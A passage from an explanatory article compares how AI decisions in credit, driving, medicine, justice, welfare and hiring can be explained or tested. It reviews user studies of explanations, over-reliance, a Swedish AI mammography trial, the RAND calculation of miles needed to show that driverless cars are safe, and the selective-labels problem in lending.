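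The case could affect many people. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, though the tools don't necessarily decide whom to reject. ECOA requires lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, but no general federal law requires the same of employers. New York City makes employers commission an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools and tell candidates that they use them. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, but applicants still have to find evidence of discrimination.

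### How the six domains compare

As with refused loans, a harmful decision in sentencing or hiring can prevent evidence that it was wrong from emerging. A prisoner, for example, can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble if released. Similarly, the pneumonia records were misleading because treatment had changed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

| Domain | Person affected | Speed of decision | Can someone reverse it? | How visible are errors? | Who most needs the explanation? |
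|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Loan applicant | Seconds to days | Often, by correcting the file or reapplying | Defaults are visible; wrongful refusals are not | Applicant, bank examiner |
| Driving | Passengers and other road users | Fractions of a second | Not after an injury | Crashes are visible; many other violations are not | Engineer, regulator, court |
| Medicine | Patient | Minutes to days | Sometimes, if staff notice in time | Treatment can hide them | Doctor, developer |
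| Criminal justice | Defendant | Days to weeks | On appeal, but nobody can return time served | Wrongful imprisonment is hard to detect | Defendant, judge |
| Welfare | Claimant and family | Weeks to years | Officials can repay money but not undo all the harm | Often hidden until people compare cases | Claimant, caseworker, court |
| Hiring | Job applicant | Sometimes within hours | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Wrongful rejections are almost invisible | Applicant, employer, regulator |

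## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to its reader. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it helps, and the answer depends on what they measure.

### Feeling informed and deciding well

Someone who receives an explanation may feel better informed, trust the system more, get better at predicting what it will do, or make better decisions. Some studies measure only the first two. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, a language model wrote explanations of charts about how AI models work, and participants rated their own understanding and trust.

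These ratings can greatly overstate how much an explanation helps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People's trust in a system can also differ from how they behave when using it. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put drivers in a simulated car that let them do other things but sometimes required them to take over. After the automation failed, the drivers' trust dropped and took time to recover, but they watched the road more closely only during the failure.

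### Passengers and supervising drivers

A passenger in a driverless taxi has few decisions to make, so an explanation mostly affects how comfortable they feel. But a driver using driver assistance has to decide when to take over, so an explanation could make the trip safer or more dangerous.

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulator that braked automatically for hazards. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car would act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

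Drivers who heard only the "how" message ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. But the combined message made drivers feel worst, while the "why" message alone made them feel best. A carmaker that chose its messages based on customers' preferences would have rejected the one with the best safety result.

The safety result is fairly weak evidence. Koo and colleagues measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. When drivers did not hear the "how" message, adding the reason made no difference.

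In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a self-driving car's explanations are wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car, with three versions of each scene in which the car drove identically but the explanation differed. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The first explanation was correct, the second gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third also gave the wrong action, stating that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

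| Average rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than drive | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

After adjustment for differences between people and scenes, explanations that gave a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and those that also misstated the action lowered it by 2.29. Confidence fell further when the action the car announced would have caused a crash.

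Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people gave lower ratings to driving that hadn't changed. But people have reason to worry when a car's explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, because the car may have misidentified the person. The worry would be misplaced if the explanation had little connection to how the car decides, as can happen with current driving models.

The experiment shows that wrong explanations are worse than correct ones, but not whether correct explanations are better than none, because every version included explanations. Participants were mostly young, with an average age of 23.6. They saw each scene three times, which may have made the mistakes more obvious.

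Vague explanations can hide mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, took 39 people on three virtual-reality drives. On one drive, the car called pedestrians "road users" and cyclists "vehicles", which hid any mistakes in identifying them. On the other two, it gave specific explanations. 1 of 22 contained a mistake on one of these drives, and 12 of 24 did on the other. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

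Vague explanations had little benefit when mistakes were rare. On a seven-point scale, passengers rated their safety at 4.89 with vague explanations and 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly always right. When half the explanations were wrong, average anxiety rose from about 2.8 to 3.9. A company could keep those passengers calmer by hiding the errors, but its engineers would still need to see the errors.

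University of Michigan researchers found that a self-driving car's explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*.

### Loan applicants

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes an early statement of why US lenders must give reasons for refusals, including the prediction that rejected applicants would gain a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit".

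There is little evidence that notices achieve this. A search of one preprint archive turned up research on how to word reasons, but no study that followed people who had received real notices. The search didn't cover journals, regulators' reports or field experiments, so better evidence may exist.

The studies it did find use stand-ins for real applicants. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) describes how researchers collected 2,432 responses about loan denials from online workers and sorted them into 60 reasons. They then reworded explanations to teach applicants about the denial, suggest what to do next and express sympathy. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) uses invented customers, such as Kevin, who earns $30,000 and wants to borrow $3,000, and offers several ways of explaining a decision. This kind of work can help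 lenders write clearer letters, but it can't show whether those letters help people get loans.

Evidence is lacking on whether applicants understand the reasons, find mistakes in their files, change their behaviour and later obtain credit. A lender could test this by randomly sending refused applicants either its usual letter or a more specific one, provided both met the legal requirements. It could then ask applicants what they thought the reasons were, and track who disputed an entry, paid down a balance or got credit within a year.

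A study of credit notices would need to report each result separately, because someone might understand a reason but be unable to act on it, or misunderstand most of the letter but notice a debt that isn't theirs. Notices probably have the best chance of helping with correcting errors, because applicants only need to know their own history, not how the model works.

### People who use a model's advice

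Loan officers, doctors and other professionals often see a model's prediction and then make their own decision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied a simple version of this task in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions.

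People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also said they were slightly more confident in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

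Seeing the formula did make a difference when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result.

These participants weren't professionals, and pricing apartments is only one task. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles about tasks in which people chose between set options. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. In data from 7,706 participants, people who received explanations with the AI advice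 did only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by making bad advice sound well founded, and average accuracy can hide the problem.

Suppose an AI recommends the right decision in 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 72 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the officer accepts 76 correct recommendations but rejects only 1 wrong one, making 77 correct decisions. The explanations improve the officer's accuracy but remove most of the bank's protection against the AI's mistakes. The bank would make 80 correct decisions if it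 followed every recommendation without involving the officer.

Another risk is that people barely read the explanation. Many participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent little time on it.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked for over-reliance in loan and hiring decisions. They reanalysed data from 242 people recruited online, who saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and one of two kinds of explanation. One kind showed how each feature had affected the case at hand, and the other gave a more general summary, such as a rule.

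Case-specific explanations helped when the AI was right. The results imply that they raised people's accuracy from about 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence, and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, their effect depended on whether people said they enjoyed demanding thinking. The explanations cut copying of the AI's mistake from roughly 28% to 11% among people who didn't much enjoy it, but raised copying from roughly 17% to 24% among those who did.

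The second result comes from only 133 decisions, so it needs repeating before anyone designs software around it. The analysis also left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

### Is bad design to blame?

These experiments may have tested badly designed explanations, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some support for this. They suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd mix of rooms, so in their fourth experiment they told some participants that the apartment was unusual. Those participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made them significantly worse at correcting its errors.

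But seeing the formula didn't make them better at it either, whereas the warning did. The researchers could write the warning because they already knew which apartments would fool the model. To give similar warnings, a bank would need a reliable way to detect unusual applications.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price before seeing the model's, and again the formula did no harm. A loan officer could take the extra time to work this way, but a driver with a second to react couldn't.

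Knowing when to doubt the system may help drivers more. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts tested displays of a car's confidence on 20 drivers in a simulator. When the displayed confidence matched the system's real reliability, drivers made more correct decisions about taking over and trusted the system more.

What drivers learn before a trip matters too. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* describes a study of 90 people who drove the same real car. eDriving, a trade site, reports that half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that stressed its capabilities, while the rest were told it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more confident, and more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly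 switched off. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

Bad design causes some over-reliance, which designers can reduce. There is much weaker evidence that a better style of explanation would turn a small average benefit into a large one. Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance.

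### Where explanations have helped

Explanations are more likely to help when they give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people judged pieces of text with an AI's help. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably made people more accurate at spotting deceptive writing. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they added almost nothing to what people could work out for themselves. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide it.

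Explanations can also help learners. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) had an AI coach explain performance driving, the kind done on a racetrack, to 41 novices. They report that the coach taught the novices effectively, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. Unlike a driver in an emergency, a learner has time to think about an explanation and try again.

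Developers also have time, and they are usually looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent apartments that their model would misprice because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula distracted people who were estimating prices, but it made the flaw easy for the researchers to find, much as a readable model helped doctors notice the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

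## When can testing take the place of explanation?

Hospitals, carmakers and banks could put less effort into explaining their models and more into measuring what happens when people use them. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that well-validated systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, do not need explanation. Some philosophers go further and reject any general demand for explanation.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

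In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to make a strong case that testing can take the place of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking them were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

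London concludes that when people know little about causes, a model's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and argues that regulators should test each model against standard care in trials, then approve it for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions.

Unlike most people who cite the pneumonia case, London also argues that the low predicted risk for patients with asthma was correct under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home, a use nobody had tested. But the researchers found the problem by reading one model's rules. A trial that sent patients home on a neural network's advice might have revealed it too, but by harming patients with asthma.

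### Pursuing the goals directly

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) questions whether there is an important black box problem at all. It argues that interpretability is poorly defined and mostly a means to other goals, such as fairness, which people may be able to reach in other ways. A company can check whether its model discriminates by comparing outcomes across groups. Amsterdam had to do this with its welfare model, even though the model was readable.

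Like Górski, Krishnan distinguishes what caused an output from what justifies it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes its comparison to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

Some of the goals still require reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works. A lender that accepted this would have to write letters more like the ones Górski proposes, and test results could not replace them.

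### Drivers and loan officers

People often explain their own decisions poorly. A driver who brakes late can't report what went wrong in their visual system, and a loan officer may sincerely give a reason for refusing a loan that did not affect the decision. London points out that people can rationalize the same decision in many ways afterwards. Governments still license drivers after a short test, so demanding more from software can seem unfair.

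A driving examiner can assume that a learner who recognises one stopped school bus will almost certainly recognise the next, even from a different angle or in the rain, but can't assume the same of a neural network. A fault in one person's driving also affects only that person's driving, whereas most of Waymo's fleet received the software release that caused its school-bus failures.

In lending, comparing models with people supports asking for more explanation. US law requires lenders to give reasons partly because a loan officer's unstated reasons might be discriminatory. If people's explanations are unreliable, investigators should check them against files and outcomes, and check a model's explanations the same way.

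### A trial of AI in breast screening

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) show how much a trial can establish without a full explanation of how the model works. They randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

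The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers would count AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
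| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target without showing that AI reduces interval cancers. The improvement in detection was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase.

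To get these results, nobody had to know which patterns in a scan the AI relied on. The trial worked because the researchers could count cancers among all the women, including those whose scans had looked clear. They also tested the whole procedure a hospital would use, including the radiologists.

The results are weaker evidence of how the same AI would perform alone, or with scanners and populations unlike those in the trial. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works elsewhere, or that clinicians and models make good decisions together. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

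Explanations could still make a tested system better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to see the AI's output with or without explanations. Haag's review of similar experiments suggests the gain would be small.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

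The most direct way to test the safety of driverless cars is to count deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when r equals the human rate:

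n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If self-driving cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Much safer cars could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing, and one with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have a 55% chance.

If one death occurs during testing, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it rises to 578 million. Showing that the cars are a little better than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence.

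In 2016, driving these distances looked impractical. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo's total grew by about 51 million miles from April through June 2026. At that pace, its cars would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and more than 50 years to cover 11 billion.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but passing it would not settle the question. The figure applies only if there have been no deaths, whoever was at fault. Their benchmark covers every kind of US road and includes motorcyclists, so it is a poor match for taxis that mostly drive in cities. The benchmark is the US death rate, which also changes over time and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

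### New software and new cities

The calculation also holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message that Jones (2025) quotes on a system-safety mailing list. Waymo changes its software far more often than every 16 months. The release behind the school-bus failures was in wide use for about two months, during which Waymo's cars drove roughly 17 million miles. Human drivers would average about 0.2 deaths over that distance. Even if the release had been three times as deadly, the chance of no deaths would have been better than even.

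Injuries give a quicker answer because they are more common. At Waymo's current rate, its cars would have about 11 injury crashes in 17 million miles, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out. But a count of injuries would not have revealed the school-bus failures, because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone.

Each new city raises the same difficulty. Waymo reports that by March 2026 its cars had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. The Atlanta total is about 2% of the distance needed to compare deaths there, even with a perfect record. Results from Phoenix are relevant to Atlanta, but someone has to argue that the roads, weather and drivers are similar enough. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS comparison, explicitly limits its results to the driverless cars studied.

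### Safety cases and simulation

A company can make that argument with a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as that its cars are safe enough to carry passengers in Atlanta, and divides it into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. For school buses, it might claim that the cars recognise the flashing lights, stay stopped until the lights go off, and do not let a remote worker's single mistake override what the cameras show. The evidence could come from recorded scenes, track tests and drills with remote staff. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim or point out a danger that the company left out.

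Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. When it changes its software, it can keep the old evidence for any part of the safety case that the change doesn't affect. Its engineers need to understand how the system works to know which parts those are. If nobody understood the system, its safety case would need much more new testing after every update.

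Simulation helps with rare events. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 realistic versions of this event, varying the distance, speed and lighting, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them, or 0.2%, so the predicted rate is one such collision every 50 million miles. Engineers can get that estimate overnight, then change the software and run the same 10,000 versions again.

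The estimate is reliable only if the simulation's assumptions are realistic. Simulated pedestrians have to move like real ones, and simulated cameras have to fail in the ways real cameras do. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The engineers also have to think of the situation before they can simulate it, which is an example of the incompleteness problem.

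Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and tests of particular scenarios, but warned that some uncertainty would remain however companies tested their cars. They therefore favoured pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 2016 RAND commentary, notes that cars released early, before their safety is certain, might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

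### The applicants a lender never learns about

A lender can observe many loan outcomes, but only for the people it approves. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because decisions by the model or by earlier loan officers determine which applicants are ever labeled "repaid" or "defaulted".

Suppose 200 applicants have a recent late payment. Loan officers approve 50 of them, mostly people who mention large savings, which nobody records in the file. Two of the 50 default. The lender refuses the other 150 and never finds out whether they would have repaid. The table shows two possibilities.

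| | Defaults among the 50 approved | Defaults among the 150 refused, had they borrowed | Default rate among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants are riskier | 2 | 30 | 16% |
| Refused applicants are equally safe | 2 | 6 | 4% |

The lender's records are identical in both cases, so a test on the 50 approved borrowers can't show which is true. A model trained on those records would predict a 4% risk for someone with a late payment. If the first row is true, the model greatly underestimates the risk, and the lender will lose money when it starts approving these people. If the second is true, the lender has been turning away applicants as safe as the ones it accepts.

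Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One method assumes that they default at some multiple of the rate among approved people with similar scores. In the example, a multiple of one produces the second row and a multiple of five produces the first, so the result depends on the multiple chosen. Another method uses credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. This adds information, but those loans may have had different terms, and people whom every lender refused are still missing from the data.

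The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Suppose a lender that normally refuses 10,000 people lends to 500 of them, chosen by lottery, and 50 default. It can estimate that about 10% of the whole group would have defaulted, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%. The experiment would cost about $180,000 under the invented figures from earlier, in which the lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $150 from each person who repays.

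Some of those 50 borrowers would also have their credit damaged by a loan the lender expected to go badly. The lender could reduce the harm by offering small loans and giving riskier applicants a lower chance of selection. If it accepts one in 20 of the riskiest group, it counts each accepted applicant from that group 20 times when estimating the overall rate.

Even this experiment measures only groups. If 90% of refused applicants would have repaid, the lender still can't tell which ones.

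### Questions that averages can't answer

Suppose 200 out of 100,000 credit files contain someone else's unpaid debt. Correcting them would barely change the model's measured accuracy. An audit of 1,000 files would find about two of the errors and show that the problem exists, but it wouldn't help most of the people affected. A letter that names the unpaid debt gives each of them a chance to notice the error.

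A regulator checking a software fix has a similar problem, since fewer school-bus incidents might only mean that the cars met fewer buses. Replaying the recorded incidents with one suspected part changed would help, but this tests an explanation, so someone has to propose a cause before designing the test.

Testing can be enough when someone has to choose between two ways of treating a large group, can observe the results for everyone affected, and will use the same system under the conditions of the test. The mammography trial comes close to meeting these conditions for the Swedish screening programme. Waymo's injury record is good evidence that its cars have caused less harm than typical drivers in the cities where they have driven most, but weaker evidence about how safe its next release will be. A lender's default records provide little evidence about whether the people it refused would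 have repaid.

People cannot learn from testing, however extensive, whether a decision used false information about them. Lenders also have a legal duty to give reasons, even when their systems test well, so a lender that had run the lottery above would still have to explain its decision to the 9,500 applicants it refused.
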